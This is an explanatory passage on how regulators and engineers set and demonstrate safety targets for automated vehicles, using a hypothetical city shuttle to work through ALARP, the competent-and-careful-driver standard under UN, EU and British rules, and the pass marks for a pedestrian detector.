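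The calculation deliberately favours safety. An English court held in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers divide the cost of the measure by the value of the harm it would prevent, then compare the result with a "disproportion factor". HSE have no formula for this factor, but their rules of thumb are up to 3 for workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

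HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion, expected once in 100,000 years, would kill 20 people and injure 340. At 2003 values, which put £1,336,800 on each death prevented, removing this risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. Multiplying this by 10 gives about £93,000 as the sum the company might reasonably have to spend.

Suppose an extra sensor costing £20,000 would halve the shuttle's risk to pedestrians over a ten-year life. At the human rate, the shuttle would injure 0.1 people in that time. If every non-fatal injury counts as "serious", at £20,500 each, the total harm is valued at about £8,600. The sensor would prevent half of that, or £4,300, so it costs 4.6 times its benefit. The city must buy it if the factor is 10, but apparently need not if the factor is 2.

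Even the second answer is weak. HSE warn that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost which exceeds the threshold by less than that is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. The sensor's cost is only 2.3 times the lower threshold, so to justify refusing it, the engineers would have to show that their inputs were already cautious.

British ministers plan to change the gross disproportion test. A judge in *Quantum v Baker* called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording", according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm also reports that the government-appointed Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* also proposes that the government, rather than individual regulators, define tolerable risk for the whole country. Ministers accepted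 the recommendations in principle and aim to finish the reforms by the end of 2027 (UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*). However, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the new definitions of risk were more than 90 days late by 30 September 2026.

The US nuclear regulator is moving in a similar direction. In July 2026 it proposed dropping the related phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation rules because it had found that its current standards leave too much room for subjective judgement (Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026)). If a proportionality test replaced gross disproportion, the shuttle's operator would find it easier to refuse the £20,000 sensor. The operator would still have to judge what is proportionate, so the test would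 be more lenient but not much more exact.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Regulators in the United States and the European Union mostly use a different phrase, absence of unreasonable risk. According to Koopman and Widen, US regulators consider how useful the product is, how many people are exposed, and how severe and likely the harm is. They also consider the state of the art, the alternative designs available and whether the maker could feasibly remove the danger. They then judge whether a particular risk is reasonable, without combining these factors into a score.

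The US vehicle regulator, NHTSA, usually makes this judgement about a single feature after a car is on sale. For example, Tesla had to recall cars that did not halt completely at stop signs. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that NHTSA's decisions have not historically considered a vehicle's overall balance of risk. A shuttle that met the tenfold target could therefore still face a recall if it regularly crept over a crossing while people were using it.

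The reverse can happen too. Koopman imagines a city full of automated cars that drive as well as an average 18-year-old, reacting quickly but missing subtle signs of danger. The roads could become more dangerous than they are today, but the regulator would have nothing to recall because the cars have no single defect that an engineer could fix. He concludes that the principle is a useful minimum but does not guarantee a positive risk balance.

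Koopman and Widen argue that absence of unreasonable risk is closer to ALARP in practice than it looks, because both lead regulators to examine whether somebody could have reduced a specific danger further. The main difference for the shuttle is timing. Its engineers would make the ALARP argument before the first journey, whereas a US regulator might examine the same danger only after complaints or injuries.

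### Who bears the risk

GAMAB and positive risk balance both compare total risk, which can fall even as some people become less safe. Suppose that one of the 100 pedestrians human drivers would injure over 500 million km uses a wheelchair. A shuttle that meets the tenfold target would injure 10 pedestrians over the same distance, but if its detector is poor at recognising wheelchairs, 5 of them might be wheelchair users. Total injuries would then have fallen by 90% while injuries to wheelchair users had risen fivefold.

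Koopman gives a more extreme case, which he does not expect to happen. In it, automated cars cut US road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and thinks they will provoke opposition even where total harm has fallen.

Koopman's point is partly a prediction about public opinion, but there is also a moral objection. Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, argue that moving risk from some people to others needs an explicit justification even when the total risk falls. They compare it to compulsory vaccination, which saves many lives but harms a few vulnerable people. Wheelchair users might also reasonably object that they never agreed to take on more risk for the benefit of others. McDermid, Burton and Porter (2023), in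 *Safe, Ethical and Sustainable*, describe the underlying conflict as between maximising safety across a whole group and giving each individual an equal right to it.

Someone who cares only about the number of injuries could reply that 90 people have escaped harm, and that delaying the shuttle to protect 4 would mean injuring the rest. Koopman and Widen accept that a rule against transferring risk may limit the technology's benefits. But the city can usually have the shuttle improved instead of choosing between running it as it is and having none. The engineers could add wheelchair users to the training data, and the city would then need to justify only the harm that remained.

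ALARP already offers some protection, because HSE (2025) apply it to hypothetical people at greatest risk rather than to the average person. This works only if the analyst picks the right hypothetical person. An analyst who considered the flower seller, but not a flower seller in a wheelchair, would miss the problem.

Menon and Alexander also describe two ways of distributing risk reduction under ALARP. With "fairness in improvement", engineers try to reduce every risk by a similar amount. With "fairness in outcome", they work on the greatest risks first, so that all risks end up at a similar level. For the shuttle, fairness in outcome would mean working mostly on the risk to wheelchair users, and other pedestrians might gain nothing. It still seems the better choice, because other pedestrians are already much safer than they were with human drivers.

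Koopman would keep positive risk balance, but as one of several conditions that a vehicle must meet. Others include no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unjustified breaches of the road rules, and no defect that would lead to a recall. Doing very well on one condition could not make up for failing another, but a vehicle that met them all would not have to be perfect. He borrows this idea from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it "satisficing."

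Adding conditions makes measurement harder. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle is no worse than human drivers for wheelchair users, the operator would need to run it for about 1.5 billion km without injuring one. In practice, the evidence would have to come from testing the detector on many images and staged encounters with wheelchairs.

### Rates too low to demonstrate

Road testing one shuttle cannot practically show that it meets even the simpler targets. Showing that it is "at least as good" with 95% confidence takes about 15 million km without an injury, or 300 years of service. The tenfold target takes ten times as long. Deaths are even rarer, at one per 74 million miles in the US according to Koopman and Widen. When they wrote, robotaxi companies were claiming one to three million miles each. A large fleet can eventually cover such distances, but after each software update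 it is unclear whether the earlier miles still count.

Engineers can estimate the rate of serious collisions sooner by extrapolating from minor ones, which are much more common. Koopman and Widen doubt how accurate these forecasts will be. A faulty update or a city-wide power cut could affect hundreds of vehicles at once, and a forecast that treats crashes as independent would miss this. Koopman and Widen also recommend following the industry's safety standards to increase confidence before deployment. The standards help with known kinds of failure, but they are incomplete for machine learning.

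Burton and McDermid conclude that a single accident rate is not enough. Such a rate is hard to demonstrate with confidence. Conditions also vary so much within the operational design domain that results from one part are weak evidence about another. The system and its surroundings change too, so past data do not reliably predict future performance. They argue for acceptance criteria specific to each scenario, and for the industry to standardise both these criteria and the methods for showing that a vehicle meets them.

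An average injury rate can hide a high risk in some conditions. Suppose the shuttle injures 30 pedestrians per 100 million km in low sun, which makes up 4% of its distance, and 0.8 the rest of the time. Its average is just under 2, so it meets the tenfold target. But in low sun it is more dangerous than the average human driver, who injures 20. With a separate criterion for low sun, the city would notice this and could take the shuttle off the street at those hours.

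Such criteria need separate baselines, because human drivers also see badly in low sun and the figure of 20 may be too strict for those conditions. Injuries in a single scenario are even rarer than injuries overall, so Burton and McDermid want to supplement accident rates with measures that engineers can predict during design and observe in service. For the shuttle, one such measure might be how often it starts braking too late for a person in its path. It could record many of these events before anyone was hurt, although the city would still need evidence of how often they lead to injury.

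Their limits are also provisional. At launch, the operator would take a baseline from similar systems and state how far results may depart from it and with what statistical confidence. The operator would refine the estimates as evidence accumulated, and the targets would change as the fleet grew and public expectations shifted. Burton and McDermid describe a UK proposal in which a separate regulator monitors vehicles in use. If one manufacturer's vehicles exceeded the target, the regulator would work with that company. If all makes had the same problem, it might revise the technical rules. With provisional limits, an operator can start without proof of a very low rate, but the first pedestrians then bear a risk that nobody has yet measured.

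### Arguing a target and ALARP together

In 2021, safety researchers proposed that the safety case for an AI component should argue both that the component meets a numerical target and that its developers have made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable. The target would come from a principle such as positive risk balance or minimum endogenous mortality.

The researchers give the example of a warehouse robot that has to recognise when a person is giving way to it. The numerical claim is that the robot wrongly sees such a signal in at most one of N cases. A final test on representative data that the developers have not used before provides the evidence. The researchers suggest that the chance of confirming the claim when it is false might have to be below 1 in 10,000. That takes about 9.2 × N test cases without an error, compared with 3 × N for the usual 95% confidence.

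The ALARP claim depends on how the developers built the component. Nobody knows, for instance, which network design or amount of training is good enough, so fixed pass marks for these would be arbitrary. The developers instead track what each measure achieves and stop when further effort brings too little improvement to justify it. After launch, they continue this work by collecting data on difficult conditions. The final test does not support this claim, because it measures the component without improving it.

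Each claim makes up for a weakness in the other. A developer might do everything practicable and still produce something too dangerous to use. The researchers mention a state-of-the-art traffic-sign recogniser that may misread one stop sign in 200, and the numerical target would rule out such a recogniser. HSE's upper limit for ALARP, 1 in 10,000, might not be strict enough to rule out an unsafe shuttle. If the shuttle were as dangerous as a human driver, the flower seller's risk would be one-twentieth of that limit, so the shuttle would have to be 20 times as dangerous as a human driver to reach it.

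A developer who has met the target, however, has no reason under that claim alone to improve further. For example, the shuttle might injure 1.5 pedestrians per 100 million km, which is within the tenfold target, when a £300 sunshade for the cameras would halve that rate. The sunshade would prevent about £320 worth of harm over ten years, so ALARP would require the city to fit it. The £20,000 sensor would now cost about 60 times its benefit, and the city could refuse it. If the shuttle could not meet the target without the sensor, the city would have to buy the sensor or keep the shuttle off the road.

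The researchers acknowledge that critics can challenge both claims. Too little is known about which safety measures work best to be sure that a developer has done everything practicable, and the numerical targets rest on too little practical experience. They propose collecting data in operation and using the results in later standards. Neither claim protects wheelchair users unless the council sets a target for them or the developers look for weaknesses that affect them under ALARP.

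## The competent and careful driver as a legal target for automated vehicles

The council cannot choose its target freely, because national and international law already set conditions for allowing automated vehicles on the road. Lawmakers often require the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver ("careful and competent" in British texts). This standard rules out comparison with drunk, distracted or reckless drivers, which settles part of the argument about baselines. But it includes no crash rate and no list of what such a driver would do. Regulators have tried to define it using equations, a death rate and a set of behaviours.

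### A driver made of equations

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It sets numerical requirements for some situations. In others, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could, according to the version reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site.

An annex contains two mathematical models of the competent and careful human driver. Engineers put a model into a simulated traffic situation, such as another car cutting in. If the modeled driver avoids a crash, the crash counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too.

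*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes the two models, which can brake but not steer. The first detects a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane. It takes 1.15 seconds to react and then, if a collision is less than two seconds away, brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². The second brakes in proportion to the threat, so it tends to start braking earlier and more gently.

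Suppose a car is closing at 10 metres per second on a slower car that begins to cut in. The driver in the first model uses up 11.5 m of the gap while reacting and about 9.5 m while braking, so they avoid a crash if the gap is at least 21 m. If the gap is 15 m, the crash counts as unpreventable, although a system that reacted in half a second could just avoid it.

Olleja and colleagues found no earlier study that checked the models against real emergencies. They took 38 near-crashes from a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers, and replaced the driver's braking in each one with the models' responses. The first model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38 events. The second braked much earlier than the volunteers, possibly because it is too sensitive to sideways movement.

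The sample is slightly biased against the first model, because it includes only drivers who avoided a crash. It is still awkward for a legal standard if its "competent and careful" driver hits cars that ordinary attentive drivers avoided. If a manufacturer shows that its system does as well as the model in a given cut-in, a critic can accept that result and still deny that the model represents a careful driver.

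The regulation also does not specify which aspect of driving to compare. Nolte and colleagues point out that "human driving performance" could refer to accident statistics, broken traffic rules or effects on traffic flow. They add that No. 157, unlike the EU rules, does not tie the comparison to the system's operational design domain.

### One death in ten million hours

The EU's Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer. A footnote suggests "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", or one death in ten million hours, which manufacturers "could" consider when they bring a vehicle to market. They may use other metrics if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

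The footnote's figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, including accidents involving careless drivers. A manufacturer could therefore meet the figure with a vehicle that still poses an unreasonable risk under the regulation's definition, which refers to careful driving.

The choice of unit also matters, because a limit set per hour is stricter per kilometre at higher speeds. If the shuttle averages 15 km/h with stops, the limit is one death per 150 million km. For a vehicle averaging 60 km/h, it is one per 600 million km. The human drivers assumed earlier kill one pedestrian per 100 million km, so they would exceed the limit at the shuttle's speed by half, even without counting passenger deaths.

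Confirming the figure with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. The shuttle runs about 3,300 hours a year, so one shuttle would need 9,000 years. Until recently, EU law capped registrations of every fully automated vehicle type at 1,500 a year, and a fleet of that size would need six years.

The regulation also sets pass marks for particular situations, which engineers can test before launch. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The shuttle, travelling at its top speed, could therefore hit the person at no more than 10 km/h.

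For vehicles that cut in, the regulation gives a formula. The automated vehicle must avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle is 30 cm into its lane, is greater than

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

Here v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking rate, ρ the time taken to start braking (0.1 seconds) and τ the time taken to reach full braking. The requirement applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Where passengers are standing or unbelted, β is 2.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². If a car cuts in front of the shuttle at a closing speed of 20 km/h, the shuttle must therefore avoid it when the time to collision is above 1.32 seconds. With everyone belted, the threshold would be 0.71 seconds. The lawmakers have thus decided part of the trade-off between collisions and passenger falls, which the shuttle's engineers would otherwise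 have had to decide.

The death rate cannot be calculated from these pass marks, because nobody knows how often each situation occurs or what happens in the situations without a formula. Under the regulation, the residual risk is instead "deemed to be acceptable" for entry into service once the approval authority is satisfied with the manufacturer's documents and audit. The manufacturer remains responsible for safety over the vehicle's lifetime.

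The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap on registrations for automated valet parking and added technical rules for it, but did not change the footnote. In a car park, the vehicle must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path, which is a stricter standard than any comparison with a human driver. The approval authority sets the pass marks for the tests.

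Germany's national rules contain more than one safety target, as Nolte and colleagues read them. Officials must revoke a permit if they cannot rule out hazards to life and limb, which, taken literally, would ban every automated vehicle. The proof required for an operating area allows the general risk typical of local traffic, while the test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. Engineers may need a court to decide which target their safety case has to meet.

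### The 2026 UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two companion texts for driverless vehicles in general. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a separate treaty whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of that treaty decides through its own national process how much of the text to adopt.

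Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of member countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice dated 30 July. UN News, however, reported that the rules would take effect in about a month.

Under both texts, the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system and test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must present a safety case, then monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities. The vehicles must record safety data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft of No. 26, found general rules on driving but no quantitative performance requirements. Under these rules, for example, the system must not cause a collision and must aim to reduce the severity of any collision it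 cannot avoid.

Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). They do so because the rules have to work in countries with different legal systems and, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes, for everything from motorway driving to complex city streets. A track test that suits a motorway lorry would reveal little about a city shuttle.

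The draft's flexibility is a problem in the United States, where federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. Sidley expects the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations. China, however, is basing its national rules on the draft and adding more detailed provisions, according to its representative's statement in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

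No. 185 sets the competent and careful driver as its minimum safety target, but only "as a general concept". In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance on those words (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under the proposal, the manufacturer explains how it determines and applies the concept, taking account of national differences. Under a later draft, summarised in the same document, manufacturers may compare the system with a reference driver, assess its behaviour or combine the two, with no presumption that one approach is better than another. The drafters submitted the guidance to the forum's session of 16–20 November 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

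The shuttle's engineers would therefore write their own definition of "acceptably safe" and defend it to the approval authority. They could base it on the first driver model in No. 157, while a rival manufacturer could use the second. Both vehicles might then win approval as equal to a competent and careful driver, even though one had passed much harder tests. This approach relies heavily on authorities to recognise a weak definition, which may be difficult for those that have seen few safety cases.

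The group was still discussing basic terms shortly before the vote. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". Some other experts asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July.

### Britain's ten principles

Britain has spent years on the same phrase. In 2022, after a four-year review, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission described three possible standards. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists them:

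- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The third standard is the easiest to check against accident statistics, but it allows a vehicle to be less safe for some groups of people. The second sounds stricter than the first, because even careful drivers sometimes cause accidents, but it requires deciding who was at fault in each accident. Everyone who replied to the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that. Some thought all three standards were too low, according to a heading in the report on the Scottish Law Commission website. The commissions recommended that ministers choose the standard.

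The government of the day proposed "competent and careful", which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed. Parliament then wrote the phrase into the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Britain's roads safer with them than without them.

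Nolte and colleagues judged the Act the most consistent of the laws they reviewed. The Act openly accepts some risk, because it defines travelling "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard". But that definition is circular until the statement specifies the standard.

Officials asked for help with this in summer 2025 and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Respondents described behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic law, but no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged. The Department for Transport counted 11 responses from safety and road-user groups, 9 from insurers and 7 from vehicle developers or manufacturers. It counted none from disability groups, which is a weakness for a standard meant to protect wheelchair users, among others.

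Some respondents objected that the plans relied too much on manufacturers' own safety cases without independent scrutiny. Others thought "absence of unreasonable risk" too vague to apply. A few suggested judging the quality of design and testing before launch and comparing vehicles with human drivers once there was enough data.

The draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, turns the standard into ten principles. Self-driving vehicles should:

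1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
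10. take account of the territory where they operate

Principle 6 differs from the rest because it describes an outcome, improved road safety for all, that nobody can observe by watching one vehicle on a test route. Under its explanatory text, manufacturers should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would count against a shuttle that often failed to detect wheelchair users. Under principle 10, any comparison with human drivers must be with sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in similar places. For the shuttle, that means such drivers on city-centre streets rather than a national average.

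Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess automated vehicles, starting with those for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

Officials considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. A vehicle's collision rate is also unknown when a minister has to decide whether to authorise it.

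The draft, on which consultation closed on 9 September 2026, therefore rests on the department's inference that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. This inference is reasonable for people. A learner who stops correctly for 40 pedestrians will almost certainly recognise the next one, even behind a rack of clothes. The shuttle might stop for the same 40 and miss the man with the rack, because its detector does not recognise people in the way the examiner assumes.

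### What each target lets a safety case conclude

The shuttle's engineers could support a different claim under each kind of target.

| Kind of target | What they could show before launch | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (British draft) | The shuttle drives as an examiner would expect on the routes and tests tried | How many people it will injure |
| Pass mark for a situation (EU rules, No. 157) | It avoids the collisions that the formula or driver model requires it to avoid | How it copes where there is no formula |
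| Rate of harm (EU footnote) | A forecast, mostly from simulation, that deaths will stay below the limit | Whether the forecast is right |
| General concept (No. 185) | It meets the engineers' own definition of a careful driver | Whether that definition is strict enough |

A behavioural test is good at finding a bad driver. If the shuttle fails to stop twice in 100 staged crossings, the city can reject it immediately. But suppose it completes 1,000 crossings without a failure and would meet 200,000 pedestrians a year in service. The city can then say with 95% confidence that the shuttle fails in at most 3 crossings per 1,000, which would still allow 600 failures a year. Most of these might hurt nobody, but human drivers, at the rate assumed earlier, would injure only one pedestrian in 20 million such meetings. The test is thousands of times too coarse to show that the shuttle is as safe as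 human drivers.

Engineers can sometimes show early on that a vehicle misses a target rate, even though confirming that it meets the target takes much longer. If the shuttle's true rate were one death in ten million hours, the chance of a death in its first year would be about 1 in 3,000, so a death that year would be strong evidence that the vehicle misses the target. In a fleet of 1,500, the same rate would mean one death every two years on average, so a single death would prove little. A behavioural target is more useful for a fleet of that size, because investigators can ask whether a careful driver would have done what the vehicle did. The Department for Transport expects to use the principles in this way when it considers penalties.

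Under Britain's Act, ministers judge a vehicle's behaviour when they authorise it, and they must report each year on how authorised vehicles perform. Combining these targets seems better than using either alone, but the annual report covers general performance, so good results from several types of vehicle could obscure one dangerous type unless officials publish results for each. In the first years, when the fleet is small, the safety case would also depend on inferring harm from behaviour, with almost no data to check that inference.

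### Whether to demand more than a careful driver

Many people think the careful and competent driver is too low a standard for automated vehicles. Respondents to the call for evidence argued that a machine with constant attention and all-round sensors should do better, and that the public might reject one that did not. Some pointed out that people hold railways and airlines to stricter standards than drivers. The research group DG Cities found that a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public support. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, asked the EU to require acceptance criteria stricter than the present level of safety, based on recent accident data for the area and service concerned. It argued that automated driving would otherwise merely continue the status quo.

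The department still chose "equivalent" and called it a minimum. It expects roads to become safer because careful drivers are already safer than average ones. A higher standard would go beyond what the UN regulation requires and could delay vehicles that would have prevented injuries. One respondent feared that very cautious vehicles would provoke human drivers into driving aggressively. Manufacturers objected that nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. Many of the behaviours that respondents listed for a better-than-careful driver were the same as those for a careful one.

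The argument from delay has some merit, and Waymo's record in the United States suggests that good automated vehicles can already outperform average drivers. The argument is weaker if the first vehicles to arrive are not good. The objection about definitions gives the manufacturers only limited support, because the call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either.

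Lawmakers have also defined a stricter standard for a narrow task. The EU's cut-in formula gives the vehicle 0.72 seconds to see the other car and 0.1 seconds to start braking, while the first driver model in No. 157 takes 1.15 seconds in total. If both times are measured from the same moment and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, a vehicle that just meets the EU formula needs 18 m to avoid a crash, while the driver model needs 21 m.

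Regulators could therefore ask for better-than-human performance where machines have a clear advantage, such as in reaction time, and keep the careful driver as the minimum for judgement, where people are still hard to match. If the shuttle had to react faster, though, it would probably brake more often for people who are not there, because its detector would have fewer video frames to base each decision on.

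## Deriving requirements for a machine-learning component from a system target

The council's target will apply to the whole shuttle, but the engineers who train the detector need a figure they can check against images. Under certain assumptions about the street, the two candidate targets, 2 injuries in 10 million km and 2 in 100 million km, correspond to tolerable miss rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Plausible changes to those assumptions can change the tolerable miss rate by more than the tenfold difference between the two targets.

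### From a hazardous behaviour to a validation target

ISO 21448 spreads the derivation over several clauses. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, condense it into five steps, which they call the generic model:

1. Engineers identify a hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Here, the shuttle keeps moving towards a person in its path.
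2. They choose a benchmark for the resulting harm, such as human drivers, who by assumption injure one pedestrian per 5 million km.
3. They derive an acceptance criterion from the benchmark, with or without a safety margin.
4. They choose test methods and turn the criterion into validation targets that a test can clearly pass or fail.
5. They run the tests and compare the results with the targets.

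A vehicle with several hazardous behaviours needs a separate derivation for each.

The standard gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes needlessly. The system may do so no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate that engineers calculate from yearly traffic and accident statistics. As Betschinske and colleagues point out, this limit is strict in that not every needless stop leads to a collision. It is also lenient, because such systems cannot prevent all the human-caused collisions counted in that rate.

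Engineers can make the comparison less crude by working out how often the behaviour leads to harm:

R = A / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severity))

A is the tolerable rate of harm, and R is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. The three probabilities are the chance that the behaviour occurs where it could hurt someone, the chance that nobody can then avert the consequences, and the chance that those consequences are severe enough to count as harm.

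Suppose the council tolerates one injured passenger per million km from needless hard braking. If someone is standing during half of these stops, loses their grip and falls in a tenth of those cases, and is injured in 40% of the falls, then 2% of the stops cause an injury. The shuttle can therefore make at most one such stop per 20,000 km.

For missed pedestrians, the calculation needs another factor, because the detector can only miss somebody who is there. An annex to ISO 21448 splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into how often its trigger occurs and how likely the behaviour is when it does. For the shuttle, this gives:

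tolerable miss rate = target / (encounters per km × chance that a miss ends in injury)

### The shuttle's pass mark

If the shuttle has to brake for a person in its path once per 100 km, this happens 500 times a year, a small share of the 200,000 pedestrians it meets. If 1 miss in 5 ends in injury, because most people get out of the way, the looser target allows a miss rate of 0.0000002 / (0.01 × 0.2), or 1 in 10,000. The shuttle would then miss one person every 20 years and injure one per century. The stricter target allows a miss rate of 1 in 100,000.

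| Encounters | Chance that a miss ends in injury | "At least as good" target | "Ten times better" target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 km | 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 per 10 km | 0.2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 per 1,000 km | 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 per 100 km | 0.8 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 1 per 100 km | 0.05 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 per 10 km | 0.8 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4 million |
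| 1 per 1,000 km | 0.05 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 2,500 |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 1,600. Under the looser target, a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 has a quarter of the allowed miss rate in one case and 400 times the allowed rate in the other.

The engineers can estimate the number of encounters by counting them while a person drives the loop. Suppose they count 100 in 10,000 km. To be cautious, they could use the upper confidence limit, about 122 at 97.5% confidence, which tightens the looser pass mark to about 1 in 12,000. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the error probabilities of the two estimates add up. If the engineers also test the detector at 97.5% confidence, their overall confidence is at least 95%.

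The chance of injury is harder to estimate, because nobody can stage real injuries. It also has to be an average over the people the detector misses, who may differ from the people it encounters. Suppose 1 encounter in 10 involves someone stepping out from behind a parked van, and a miss injures these people 80% of the time, compared with 13% for everyone else. The average over all encounters is then about 20%. But if these people account for half of the detector's misses, the average over misses is 46.5%, and the pass mark tightens to about 1 in 23,000.

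Betschinske and colleagues note that these probabilities can also depend on the vehicle. A shuttle that keeps close to the kerb will have more encounters than one that doesn't. Pedestrians who learn that it always stops may step out more often. If encounters rose to one per 10 km, an unchanged detector would lead to ten times as many injuries. The manufacturer cannot simply reuse figures from an older shuttle, because there is no established method for adjusting them to a new system.

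The calculation so far also assigns the whole injury target to the detector. A late response by the brake controller can injure pedestrians too, and the rates of harm from different causes add up. If the engineers reserve half of the target for other causes, the detector's looser pass mark becomes 1 in 20,000.

If the law refers only to a competent and careful driver, engineers have no injury rate to start from. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe an attempt to supply numbers. Expert assessors rate human drivers, and researchers express acceptable driving as mathematical relationships between road users. The proof of concept covers only following distance on highways, and extending it to every scenario and driving culture in Europe would take far more work.

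### Why model metrics do not measure harm

Developers usually report a detector's performance with other measures. Recall is the share of people in the test images whom the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Robustness is how much an image can change before the output becomes wrong.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mismatch with two sample claims from an earlier safety-case template. The first is that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template includes no argument for how the second figure affects the first.

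One difficulty is that failing to detect a person in a single image rarely means missing them altogether. At 30 km/h, with the gentle braking that EU rules assume for standing passengers, the shuttle needs about 14.5 m to stop. If a person comes into view 25 m ahead, it must start braking within about 1.3 seconds. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 12 in that time.

Suppose one detection is enough to make the shuttle brake. A detector that misses 10% of frames at random would miss all 12 frames about once in a trillion encounters. A second detector misses only 0.1% of frames, but its misses come in unbroken runs, so it fails to detect one person in 1,000 in any frame. It therefore misses ten times as many people as the looser target allows, even though its recall is 99.9% and the first detector's is 90%.

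Real errors are not independent, because consecutive frames look similar and share conditions such as low sun. Burton notes that later processing can filter out scattered errors, while consecutive ones are harder to catch. He therefore suggests requiring a pedestrian detector to find each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, with position errors small enough to avoid a collision. For the shuttle, the critical range might be 25 m and N might be 12. If the engineers wait for several detections before braking, to avoid needless stops, N has to be smaller.

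Some missed detections matter more than others. Missing a person 80 m away may have no consequences if the detector finds them at 30 m. Salay and colleagues account for this by defining "hazardous misperception patterns", each of which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. In one example, a car waits to turn left and fails to detect an oncoming vehicle for several frames. A pattern could also specify missed detections within 20 m in at least 30% of frames.

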